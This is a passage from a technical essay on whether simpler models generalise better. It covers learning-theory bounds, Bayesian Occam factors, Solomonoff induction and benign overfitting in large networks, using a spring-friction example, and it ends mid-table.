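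The bound above depends on the number of functions in the class and not on what they look like, so it does not show that simpler functions generalise better. A class of functions with short descriptions must be small, because few descriptions are short, but a small class need not consist of simple functions. Daniel Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), proves a theorem very similar to that of Blumer and colleagues which, read in the same way, would justify preferring more complex hypotheses. Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes the point with an arbitrary class. All possible rules are numbered, and with n examples the class contains only the rules whose numbers are primes up to n. Most of these will be very long programs when n is large, yet there are only about n/ln n of them. With 1,000 examples, the chance that some rule in the class fits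 them all but has a true error of 1 percent or more is below 1 percent.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend the original theorem against part of this attack. They argue that an algorithm that searches the most complex hypotheses makes no sense in general, because one hypothesis can have infinitely many descriptions and there may be no longest one. A search for simple hypotheses has a natural starting point, since a learner who knows almost nothing about the target can begin with the shortest descriptions and raise the length limit until the class includes a function that works. But they regard this as a practical convenience and agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more accurate. Judea Pearl had already noted in 1978 that an arbitrary set with the same number of hypotheses would have given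 identical results.

The objection does not affect Sterkenburg's argument, which concerns classes from the start. However, the argument applies equally to a restriction taken from physics and to any other restriction of equal size. With rounded coefficients, for example, the useless class with only a constant and a multiple of v² has the same gap of 0.09 as αx + βv. If αx + βv does better, it must be because its approximation error is lower.

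### When the preference for simplicity costs data

Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues examine what happens when the truth is complex. They compare two families of models, the first with a lower VC dimension than the second and neither contained in the other. In a "simple world" the data come from a function in the first family plus noise, and in a "complex world" from a function in the second. They then derive how many examples are enough for a method to pick a function from the right family with a chosen probability.

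Their formulas give sample sizes if the families have VC dimensions of 2 and 10, errors range from 0 to 1, the best function in the right family beats the best in the wrong one by 0.2, and the failure probability is 0.05. Minimising training error alone needs about 5,000 examples in either world. Structural risk minimisation needs about 2,250 in the simple world but about 9,000 in the complex one. With enough data, both methods choose correctly in both worlds.

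Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity "provably slows down" learning in some situations. Sterkenburg thinks this may go too far, since the numbers of examples in their analysis are upper limits that hold for any source of data, and a method may need fewer. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their analysis excludes nested families, so it doesn't directly cover the choice between a line and a cubic, or between the spring laws with and without friction. Still, it is hard to see how a penalty on the larger class could help when the true model belongs to that class and data are scarce, so a modeller who imposes a short equation on a system governed by a long one should expect worse results.

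### Where the guarantee stops

The bounds tend to be loose because they must hold for the worst possible source of data. In 1992, experiments by David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro showed that learners often need far fewer examples than the theory requires. The bounds usually give no information about modern neural networks, many of which predict well even though they fit their training data perfectly, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*.

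The 95 percent in a typical guarantee means that at least 95 percent of possible training sets would give trustworthy training errors, not that the particular formula the researcher ended up with has a 95 percent chance of being good. The guarantee also requires her to choose the class before she looks at the data. If she first finds a complicated curve through all her points and then declares a class that contains only that curve, the class's tiny VC dimension guarantees nothing.

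The examples must also be independent, which matters especially for physical systems. A thousand readings taken a millisecond apart during one swing of the mass are nearly identical, so they contain much less information about other swings than a thousand separate experiments would. Treating them as independent would make the calculated gap far too small.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects more basically that Occam's razor should help scientists find the true theory, whereas learning theory offers only accurate prediction, and only while the source of the data stays the same. Acting on a prediction can change that source. For example, an engineer who learns how a spring behaves in small swings may then build a machine that stretches it much further than in the original data.

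For physics-based models, the most serious limit is that the bound does not cover conditions outside the range of the measurements. If the researcher measures only swings no wider than x = 1, the bound does not apply to a release from x = 3, however many measurements there are and however much the VC dimension is reduced.

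## Does probability theory favour simpler models?

Learning theory bounds the gap between a model's error on training data and its error on new data, but it assigns no probability to any particular law. In Bayesian statistics, a scientist gives each model a prior probability, which expresses how plausible the model is before the data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. Rescaling these products to add up to one gives the models' posterior probabilities.

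Simpler models can gain an advantage from either the prior or the probability of the data, as *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) points out. A scientist can give them a higher prior, as Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed in 1921. But even if she gives two models equal priors, the data will often be more probable under the simpler one.

### How a flexible model loses probability

The physicist David MacKay explained this with a picture of a tree that has a box showing on either side of its trunk, both the same height and colour. There could be one box behind the tree or two. Two boxes could have many combinations of heights and colours, so the two-box model divides its probability among all of them. If boxes came in ten heights and five colours, all equally common, only one pair in fifty would match. The picture is therefore about fifty times more probable if there is one box than if there are two.

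The probability that a model gives to the whole data set is its marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, define it as the probability of generating the data with parameters drawn at random from the prior:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw,

where D is the data, M the model and w its parameters. Ordinary fitting keeps only the best parameter values. The marginal likelihood is an average over all values, and a model that allows many bad values has a low average.

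Suppose the spring researcher has 200 measurements of the acceleration, enough to estimate the friction coefficient with a typical error of 0.05. Model A sets the coefficient to zero. Model B allows any value from −0.5 to 0.5, all equally probable beforehand. Under A, her estimate should follow a narrow bell curve around zero. Under B, it could fall almost anywhere in a range of length 1, so the probability density is about 1 throughout.

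If her estimate is −0.05, one standard error from zero, the density under A is 4.8, so the data favour A by 4.8 to 1, even though B includes a coefficient that fits slightly better. If the estimate is −0.15, three standard errors from zero, the density under A is 0.089, and the data favour B by about 11 to 1.

| Distance of the estimate from zero | B allows −0.5 to 0.5 | B allows −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
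| 0 errors | 8 to 1 for A | 80 to 1 for A |
| 1 error | 4.8 to 1 for A | 48 to 1 for A |
| 2 errors | 1.1 to 1 for A | 11 to 1 for A |
| 3 errors | 11 to 1 for B | 1.1 to 1 for B |
| 4 errors | 370 to 1 for B | 37 to 1 for B |

The penalty on B is its Occam factor, which is the width of the range of coefficients that remain plausible after seeing the data, divided by the width of the range allowed before. Here it is about 0.125 divided by 1, or one eighth. If B's best-fitting coefficient is three standard errors from zero, it makes the data 90 times as probable as A does. Multiplying by the Occam factor reduces this ratio to about 11 in favour of B.

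The plausible range shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of measurements. According to *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), an extra parameter must therefore improve the fit by an ever larger factor before the data favour including it. Akaike's criterion has a fixed penalty for each parameter, so it would admit friction once the estimate was 1.4 standard errors from zero, however much data there was. The stricter test still accepts real effects when there is enough data, because the improvement in fit grows much faster than the penalty. If the researcher had 800 measurements and estimated the coefficient at −0.1, the data would favour B by nearly 190 to 1.

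The Occam factor depends on how widely a model spreads its predictions, not directly on how many parameters it has. The sine classifier from learning theory, for example, has one parameter but can label three points in all eight possible ways. If the settings that produce these labellings are equally probable, the model gives each labelling a probability of one eighth, as tossing a fair coin for each point would, so it favours none of them. Like the argument from learning theory, this one supports seeking parsimony through constraints.

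### The prior decides how strong the penalty is

Widening B's range tenfold turned odds of 11 to 1 into nearly even odds, although the data and the best-fitting coefficient stayed the same. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, shows the same dependence with Jeffreys's example of a falling ball. One law for the distance fallen has terms in time and time squared, and its rival adds a term in time cubed. Fowlie treats the marginal likelihood as a series of forecasts, with each law predicting each measurement from the earlier ones. Over four measurements the simpler law forecast better by factors of about 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2, or about 120 to 1 in all. Its biggest gain came at the third measurement, because the first two had roughly fixed its two coefficients but not its rival's three.

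That result assumed that the cubic coefficient could plausibly be as large as 50 metres per second cubed. Such a wide range might suit a fluttering sheet of paper, but someone looking for a slow change in the strength of gravity would expect a coefficient far below 1. With that prior, the two laws are about equally well supported. The physicist Edwin Jaynes warned in 1979 that Bayes's theorem is usually consistent with Ockham's principle but sometimes contradicts it, depending on the prior information. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) adds that the prior implicitly defines which kind of complexity the marginal likelihood penalises, and that this may not be the kind that matters for the task.

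### Simplicity as a prior

The other way to favour simple models is to make them more probable from the start, which requires a measure of simplicity. Information theory provides one. In the most efficient code, recording an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an event of probability one eighth takes 3 bits. Conversely, any code for hypotheses defines a prior in which a hypothesis described in L bits has weight 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight.

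Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to record the data with its help. In the friction example, stating the coefficient as precisely as the data allow takes about 3 bits, which is equivalent to the Occam factor of one eighth. If the estimate is three standard errors from zero, including friction shortens the record of the data by 6.5 bits. The net saving of 3.5 bits corresponds to the odds of 11 to 1. Some programs that search for equations score them by description length.

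Duersch and Catanach (2021), in *Parsimonious Inference*, put a prior of this kind on whole model descriptions. They fitted polynomials of up to degree 20 to only 12 points. Standard training produced overconfident fits, even when the researchers used 1,000 extra points to decide when to stop training. With their prior, they found much simpler polynomials, and when they averaged over many of these, the uncertainty grew outside the range of the data, as it should.

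The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov measured the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Ray Solomonoff had proposed something similar in 1964 and built a general method of prediction on it. His prior for a string is roughly the chance that a universal computer, one able to imitate any other, would print that string when fed random bits, so strings with short programs are the most probable.

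*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a sequence that begins with ten zeros. A program that prints zeros forever is very short, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and is longer. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has more weight, so Solomonoff prediction favours another zero. With enough data, its predictions almost surely converge on the correct probabilities if a computable process produced the sequence. Hutter (2011) calls Kolmogorov complexity a "universal objective measure of complexity" in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*.

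### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Neth notes that some universal computers have basic operations that make "ten zeros, then ones" the shorter program, and a scientist using one of them would predict a one after seeing ten zeros. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in 1955 with the invented colour "grue". Something is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, and a language that treats grue as basic makes "all emeralds are grue" a simpler claim than "all emeralds are green".

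Physicists face a milder form of the problem. The restoring force on a pendulum is a single term if the language includes the sine function, but a polynomial needs infinitely many terms to match it exactly. Choosing the candidate terms for a method such as SINDy is therefore a judgement about which laws are simple.

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity usually reply with the invariance theorem. Any universal language can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so a string's complexity in two languages differs by at most a constant. For a very long sequence, this constant has a negligible effect on the complexity per symbol. The theorem is much less helpful for a short equation and limited data. If the translation program takes 1,000 bits, the prior odds of two equations may differ between the languages by a factor as large as 2^1000, while the dispute about friction above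 was over only a few bits. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that the difference for a given sequence "can be literally anything" if one chooses the two languages after fixing the sequence.

Another reply is that predictions based on different languages almost surely converge as data accumulate. But no algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior, so users have to approximate it, and Neth argues that the approximations are not guaranteed to converge in this way. His argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method of prediction, one can build a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the method gives the lower probability. The sequence is computable, but the method never learns to predict it. Two approximations can fail on different sequences, so they need not agree even in the long run.

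Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the theory. The same family of priors can be defined without giving short programs extra weight, and the guarantee of convergence depends only on giving some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class. Every computable method of prediction also corresponds to some code, so every method favours what is simple in some language, and the advice to prefer simplicity has no content until someone chooses the language. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports that neural networks favour functions of low approximate Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg therefore regards this finding as a description of one particular inductive bias, whose suitability still depends on the data.

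One general argument for simpler hypotheses holds whatever language is used to describe them. The forum discussion *Gelman Against Parsimony* includes the point that the probabilities of infinitely many competing hypotheses must add up to no more than one. Only finitely many hypotheses have short descriptions, so nearly all the long ones must be very improbable. The argument is weak because a particular long hypothesis can still be the most probable.

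### Does the more probable model predict better?

Comparing marginal likelihoods shows which model, with its prior, made the observed data more probable. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is the right comparison for testing fixed hypotheses, but that someone choosing a model for prediction wants to know how well it will predict after training. The two criteria can favour different models because the marginal likelihood scores a series of forecasts and gives the first few, made when the model has learned almost nothing, as much weight as the last.

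One experiment used 100 noisy points from a curve made of waves of nine frequencies. A model with all nine frequencies had 18 coefficients, and a model with three had six. Both had the same wide prior on each coefficient. The larger model fitted the true curve much better, but the marginal likelihood favoured the smaller one by tens of billions to one. The larger model predicted new points better once both were fitted to about 50 points, but the marginal likelihood did not favour it until they were fitted to 297.

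The spring example is similar. With 200 measurements, including friction improves predictions, but if the estimate is −0.1, the marginal likelihood is about equal for the two laws. If B allows the range from −5 to 5, the marginal likelihood favours the false law by 11 to 1.

Lotfi and colleagues also compared 25 neural networks trained to classify small photographs. When the prior on the weights was vague, the networks with higher marginal likelihoods tended to be less accurate. This was partly because they had to approximate the marginal likelihood, which nobody can calculate exactly for a large network. As a partial remedy, they scored only the later forecasts. This score, the conditional marginal likelihood, favoured the correct model in the wave experiment and was more closely related to accuracy among the networks.

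Later work has narrowed the dispute without settling it. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, an ICLR blog post responding to the 2022 critique, notes that the conditional marginal likelihood is close to cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training. It uses a simple regression to show that all these scores can fail to predict generalisation. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) concludes that the marginal likelihood is unreliable for choosing between models when researchers use it to tune many settings. But *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) considers it a reasonable guide. In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) accept that it does not always track generalisation but defend its practical record. Andrew Gordon Wilson was also an author of the 2022 critique.

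### Neal and Gelman's objection

Radford Neal, a statistician who helped develop Bayesian neural networks, thought that Bayesians don't need Occam's razor as a separate principle, because it already follows from probability theory wherever it is valid. He also objected to using it to justify keeping models small. When a simple model beats a complex one on a clearly complex problem, he recommended building a different complex model that captures whatever made the simple one succeed.

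The statistician Andrew Gelman has defended this view for two decades. In *Against parsimony* he says he often uses simple models because they are easier to fit and understand, but does not believe they are better. In a comment on Jeffreys's work, Gelman (2010) calls Ockham's razor "at best an irrelevance" in the social science problems he has seen, and warns that it can lead researchers to accept models that leave out important factors. *Against parsimony, again* (2005) concedes that parsimony can guard against overfitting when a researcher simply searches for the best-fitting parameters. Gelman's alternative is a hierarchical model, in which the parameters themselves follow a distribution that the data help to determine. For twenty springs made by one factory, a hierarchical model gives each spring its own stiffness but estimates from the data how much the stiffnesses vary. If they turn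 out to be nearly identical, the model behaves almost as if it had one stiffness, so nobody has to decide in advance how many parameters to allow.

In the friction example, a sensible prior reduces the error without requiring the researcher to choose between the laws. Suppose she has 20 measurements and keeps the friction term but gives it a prior centred on zero with a typical size of 0.1. This pulls her estimate about 70 percent of the way to zero. The added squared error then averages 0.0036, against 0.005 if she leaves friction out and 0.0125 if she estimates it freely. With 200 measurements it averages 0.0010, still lower than for either alternative. The benefit depends on the prior being about the right size. With a typical size of 1, the added error at 20 measurements would be 0.012, hardly better than the free estimate.

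The wave experiment had the same outcome. Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior that favoured smaller coefficients at higher frequencies, as in the true curve. The model then predicted well with both few and many data points, and the marginal likelihood favoured it. The marginal likelihood had earlier favoured three frequencies because the larger model had a poor prior, not because having fewer terms was an advantage.

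In a reply that Gelman published in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), MacKay wrote that he thought Gelman actually agreed with him about Occam factors. They are close on the mathematics, since both average over parameters instead of picking the best values. In practice, they disagree about whether to delete a term whose effect might be small or keep it under a prior that holds it near zero. Gelman's answer had not changed in 2024, when he wrote "I think complex models are better" in *Is there a balance to be struck between simple hierarchical models* (2024).

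### Physical laws as narrow priors

A precise physical law permits few outcomes, so in Bayesian terms it is a narrow prior. In the early twentieth century, astronomers tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit by an undiscovered planet, by debris or by a change to Newton's law of gravity. Each explanation could be adjusted to fit many different orbits. General relativity allowed almost no adjustment and matched the observed orbit. William Jefferys and James Berger calculated in 1991 that it has a much higher marginal likelihood than the alternatives, as Lotfi and colleagues recount. Few people would call the equations of general relativity simpler than Newton's, but the theory has a high marginal likelihood because it made a definite prediction that turned out to be correct.

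The spring example shows both the benefit and the risk of a narrow law. Suppose the researcher estimates the friction coefficient at −0.15, and an engineer had already calculated a value of −0.1 from the properties of the air. The data favour the engineer's law over model B, which allows values from −0.5 to 0.5, by 4.8 to 1, and over the frictionless model A by about 55 to 1. If the engineer had mistakenly calculated −0.35, the data would favour B over the engineer's law by 370 to 1, and would favour even the frictionless model over it by 33 to 1. With this measurement error, the data can favour a narrow law over B by at most 8 to 1, but there is no limit to how strongly they can favour B over a narrow law.

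The researcher must choose the law before seeing the data, as with the guarantees of learning theory. A law copied from her estimate of −0.15 would beat B by the full 8 to 1, as would a law copied from any other estimate she might have obtained well inside B's range. Lotfi and colleagues similarly note that a prior concentrated on a badly overfitted solution has a high marginal likelihood but generalises poorly.

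Physics often provides such independent information even when it does not fix a parameter's value. Duersch and Catanach observe that models built on well-understood physical principles often come with plausible ranges for their parameters, whereas the weights of a neural network lack such physical meaning. Friction, for example, opposes motion, so its coefficient B cannot be positive. Knowing this halves B's range and, at an estimate of −0.15, raises the odds against the frictionless law from 11 to 1 to about 22 to 1. The added physics makes the model with friction more probable here because it narrows that model's predictions without removing the friction term.

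## Do very large networks refute the argument?

Many neural networks have more parameters than training examples and match every example exactly, including any errors in the data, yet predict new cases well. Researchers call this benign interpolation, or benign overfitting. It conflicts with the case for restricting a model class, which assumes that a class flexible enough to fit noise will fit it and then predict badly.

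### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how flexible ordinary networks are. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several networks twice, once with the true labels and once with a randomly chosen label for every training image. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can match them only by memorising them.

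| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 86% | 100% | 10% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76% | 99.8% | 10% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52% | 100% | 10% |

All three networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. These figures come from training without the usual regularisers. Adding them raised Inception's test accuracy only from 86 to 89 percent. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95 percent of randomly assigned labels.

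The random labels show why capacity bounds give no useful information about such networks. A capacity bound depends on the model class and the number of examples, not on the labels, so it must hold for every source of data, including one with random labels. With random labels, the gap between training error and true error was about 90 percentage points, so any valid bound for this network and 50,000 examples must allow a gap that large. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the gap was only 14 points.

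Applying the bound only to the part of the class that training can reach doesn't solve the problem, because if that part were small, training would have failed on the random labels, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. They add that noise makes the problem worse. If 10 percent of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible rule disagrees with 10 percent of new labels, while a network that fits its training data perfectly has a training error of zero. The gap between that network's training error and its error on new data is therefore at least 10 percentage points, however much data there is.

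None of this contradicts Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem, because a method without a guarantee can still do well on a particular source of data.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied what happens as a model class grows past the point where it can fit all the training data. In one experiment they trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model was a weighted sum of N randomly chosen waves, and training adjusted only the weights. As N grew, the test error first fell and then rose, as the classical account predicts. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough waves to fit every training image but could not classify new digits at all. Beyond this interpolation threshold the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum, and it was lowest in the limiting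 case of infinitely many waves.

The curve is named for its two descents. Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for a network with a single hidden layer trained on 4,000 images. It peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or one for each of the ten outputs for each image. A network of that size has only about 50 hidden units.

Double descent doesn't mean that a larger model always predicts better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the curve depends on the noise, the strength of the signal, the features, the training method and the regularisation. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need a billion parameters to fit all of ImageNet. Many networks for that task had fewer, so the classical curve may have applied to them. Mathematicians can derive double descent for linear regression and some related models, but according to *Deep Learning Theory through the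 Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a complete theory "remains elusive".

### How training chooses among perfect fits

Past the threshold, many functions in the class fit every example, so something other than fit must determine which one training finds. Suppose a linear model has two weights, and its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and output 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, such as (5, 0), (−5, 5) or (1, 2).

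Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. In this example, each step changes the weights by some multiple of the inputs (1, 2). If both weights start at zero, the second stays twice the first, and the only such pair that fits is (1, 2). This solution also has the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Its norm is about 2.2, while that of (5, 0) is 5. Zhang and colleagues show that the same reasoning works for any number of examples and weights. Researchers call this effect implicit regularisation because the method keeps the weights small without an explicit instruction to do so.

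A larger class contains more functions that fit the data, so the smallest norm among them can be lower. In the experiment with waves, the norm was largest at the interpolation threshold and then fell along with the test error. Belkin and colleagues regard choosing the smoothest function that fits the data as a form of Occam's razor.

The spring example shows how a small norm can make perfect fitting harmless. Without friction, the true law is acceleration = −x. Suppose the researcher has 20 measurements from a swing of size 1, each with a typical error of 0.5. If she fits one weight, for the position, her predictions have a typical error of about 0.11. She then adds random electronic readings unrelated to the spring, each of typical size 0.005, as further inputs.

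- With 19 such readings, the model has 20 weights for 20 measurements, and only one solution fits. It needs huge weights on the faint readings to reproduce the noise. It typically misses new accelerations by about 2, although no true acceleration in the swing exceeds 1.
- With 10,000 readings, the smallest-norm solution also fits all 20 measurements exactly, but its typical error is about 0.11 again. It spreads the noise over thousands of tiny weights, whose effects nearly cancel in a new case.

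In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) analyse such solutions in linear regression. They describe each solution as the sum of a simple part, which predicts, and a spiky part, which absorbs the noise without doing much harm to the predictions.

The model with 10,001 weights may not be more complex than the model with one. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that researchers had miscounted the parameters. Statisticians often replace the raw count with an effective number of parameters, which reflects how strongly the predictions respond to the training data. In the spring example, noise in the measurements disturbs new predictions about as much with 10,001 weights as with one, so the larger model has about one effective parameter. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that, for several of the methods Belkin and colleagues tested,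 performance plotted against the effective number follows the classical U-shaped curve. The criticism does not cover deep networks, which may or may not also become simpler as they grow.

### Simplicity as a preference among functions

These results suggest that parsimony still matters, but as a preference among functions in a large class. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) recommends the general approach of combining a very flexible class with a soft bias toward simple solutions. His main example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty on its coefficients that grows steeply with the power of x. With this penalty, training finds a straight line if the data lie on one and uses higher powers as needed if the data are more complicated. A polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty can fit pure noise exactly, yet it describes structured data reasonably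 well.

Wilson argues that older theory already explains this behaviour. One bound resembles the earlier one for finite classes, but it replaces the number of functions with a weight P that the modeller gives to each function before seeing the data. With m examples and failure probability d,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/d)) / (2m)).

Suppose P is 2^−L for a function that takes L bits to describe in some code. With 50,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.05, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits has a true error at most 0.24 above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes will almost never compress below about 166,000 bits, the information in the labels themselves, and the bound then exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Unlike a capacity bound, this bound distinguishes the two networks. Wilson cites a bound of this type that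 guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether a bias towards simple functions lets large networks generalise. They varied the strength of this bias and kept the network the same. The network had to learn a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules, and the network, with ten layers of 40 units, could represent all of them. The researchers trained it until it matched the answers for 64 combinations and tested it on the other 64.

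About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules match any given set of 64 answers, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. The network did much better with small initial weights, which give it a strong preference for simple rules. Larger initial weights weakened this preference, and the network made many more errors when the true rule was simple. Both versions did badly when the true rule was very complex.

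Even the weaker preference for simple rules made the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule. But the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex rules still made up most of the total probability. Under the strong preference, a rule's probability roughly halves with each extra bit. This cancels the doubling, so the network is about equally likely to start at any level of complexity.

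Another test compared this preference with a hard limit. The researchers discarded every rule above a chosen complexity and trained on 100 inputs. For the learner that picked at random, the error was lowest when the limit equalled the true rule's complexity, and it rose steadily as the limit increased. For the strongly biased network, raising the limit hardly mattered. When the limit was below the true rule's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. In this experiment, then, a hard limit helped the learner that had no preference but was nearly redundant for the one with a strong preference.

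### Is the preference a good one?

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training often favours simple functions, but they say no one has explained why this should lead to good predictions. They know of no theorem about the simplicity of individual functions comparable to the classical theorem about classes of functions. In their view, calling the preference Occam's razor hides an assumption about the problem.

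Wilson's bound does not remove the difficulty, because it holds for any weighting of functions fixed in advance, including one that favours convoluted functions. The bound is tight only if functions that are short in the chosen code also fit the data, and whether they do depends on the data.

The smallest-norm rule also depends on how the modeller describes the problem. It worked in the spring example because the position was a much larger input than the faint readings. If the researcher recorded the position in a unit a thousand times larger, the numbers would be a thousand times smaller. The smallest-norm solution would then almost ignore the position, use the faint readings to memorise the measurements, and predict nearly zero acceleration everywhere else, even though her records contained the same information.

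Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with real data. Their smallest-norm fit to images of handwritten digits had a test error of 1.2 percent. After they preprocessed the images to bring out local patterns, the error fell to 0.6 percent, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

Some theorems do connect the norm of a single function to its error, but they make assumptions about the true function. Belkin and colleagues prove one for data without noise, assuming that the true function has a finite norm. The largest difference between the true function and any function that fits the data is then at most the sum of their norms times a certain factor, so the smallest-norm fit has the best guarantee. The factor shrinks as (n/log n)^(1/d) grows, where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs. With two inputs, going from 10,000 examples to a million raises this quantity from 33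 to 269. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, it rises only from 1.009 to 1.014, so the theorem is of little use for images. It is more promising for a physical system with few variables.

Researchers can also test whether the preference for simple functions suits a problem by changing that preference. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, the small function that each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual choice, which replaces negative numbers with zero, favours simple functions. For each data set, they searched for the activation function that gave the best predictions. This brought almost no improvement when the task was to sort images into classes. When the network had to output the class number as a quantity, irregular activation functions improved its predictions and led it to compute more complex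 functions. On 16 collections of tabular data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with the new activation functions did about as well as the trees.

These results show that the usual preference is not best for every task, but they leave open how well it suits physics. Class numbers jump from one image to another, while the force of a spring changes smoothly with its position.

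Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the preference. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Another is to argue that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. A third is to look for facts about a particular domain, such as the statistics of natural images. Physical knowledge about a system is a reason of this third kind. The spring researcher can infer from it that position matters and electronic readings do not, whatever units she uses.

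### Small data and extrapolation

Large networks show that good generalisation does not require a small model class, but results from Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that restrictions can still help. Their fully connected network and small Inception network had similar numbers of parameters, and both could memorise random labels. But Inception classified 86 percent of test images correctly, and the fully connected network only 52 percent. Inception is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it treats a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. The networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this restriction. Still, Inception's advantage cannot come from a capacity small enough for the classical bounds to apply, because it can memorise random labels.

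Knowledge of images also improved accuracy without any change to the network. On ImageNet, Inception reached 60 percent accuracy without regularisers and 67 percent with a general penalty on large weights. It reached 73 percent when the researchers instead trained it on cropped or recoloured copies of the images, whose labels they knew to be unchanged.

Even when data are scarce, where restrictions should matter most, a soft preference can provide much of the same benefit. Wilson fitted polynomials to data from three functions of varying complexity, using training sets of many sizes. At every size, a degree-15 polynomial with his growing penalty matched or beat both a degree-2 polynomial and an unpenalised degree-15 one. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, also report that flexible models with a soft bias toward simplicity are competitive on both small and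 large data sets. Wilson cites similar findings for symmetry, including on molecules, where a soft preference for the right symmetry often worked as well as building it in.

These successes still depend on a preference that suits the problem. With 20 measurements, the spring model with 10,001 weights only matched the one-weight law, and only because the position happened to be the largest input. A modeller who knows the form of the law does not have to rely on that coincidence. But if the assumed form is wrong, a soft preference is better because enough data can override it.

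The evidence from large networks bears much less on extrapolation. Zhang, Belkin, Mingard and their co-authors all tested their models on data from the same source as the training data, and Belkin's theorem covers only the region the training examples come from. Dubova and colleagues call it an open question how well such models generalise to entirely new settings.

A preference for simple functions may even do harm. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that simple solutions to hard problems often rely on superficial features that happen to work in the training data, so they can pass a test on held-out data but fail when conditions change.

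The limiting model in Belkin's experiment with waves shows the difficulty of learning a physical law this way. It adds up bell-shaped curves that are centred on the training points and fade to zero with distance. If the spring researcher trained it on swings no wider than 1, it could predict the force within that range very accurately. But it would predict almost no force for a spring stretched far enough beyond 1, even with more measurements from the same range.

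## Is it simplicity that helps, or correct knowledge of the system?

Restricting a model makes it less flexible and also builds in an assumption about the system, which may be true or false. The spring researcher's decision about friction is simple enough for us to calculate the two effects separately.

When the mass swung out to 1 and her measurements had errors of typical size 0.5, the false law without friction predicted better until she had 50 measurements. Rounder numbers make the general rule easier to see. Suppose the mass swings out to about 1.4, so that the square of its velocity averages 1, and the random error has variance 1. An estimate of the friction coefficient from n measurements is typically off by about 1/√n, which adds 1/n on average to the squared error of her predictions. Leaving friction out makes the coefficient wrong by 0.1, which adds 0.1², or 0.01.

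The two errors are equal at 100 measurements, so the false law predicts better with fewer than 100 and worse with more. If the spring had no friction, leaving out the friction term would help at every sample size.

| True friction coefficient | Error added by leaving friction out | Measurements beyond which estimating friction predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never |
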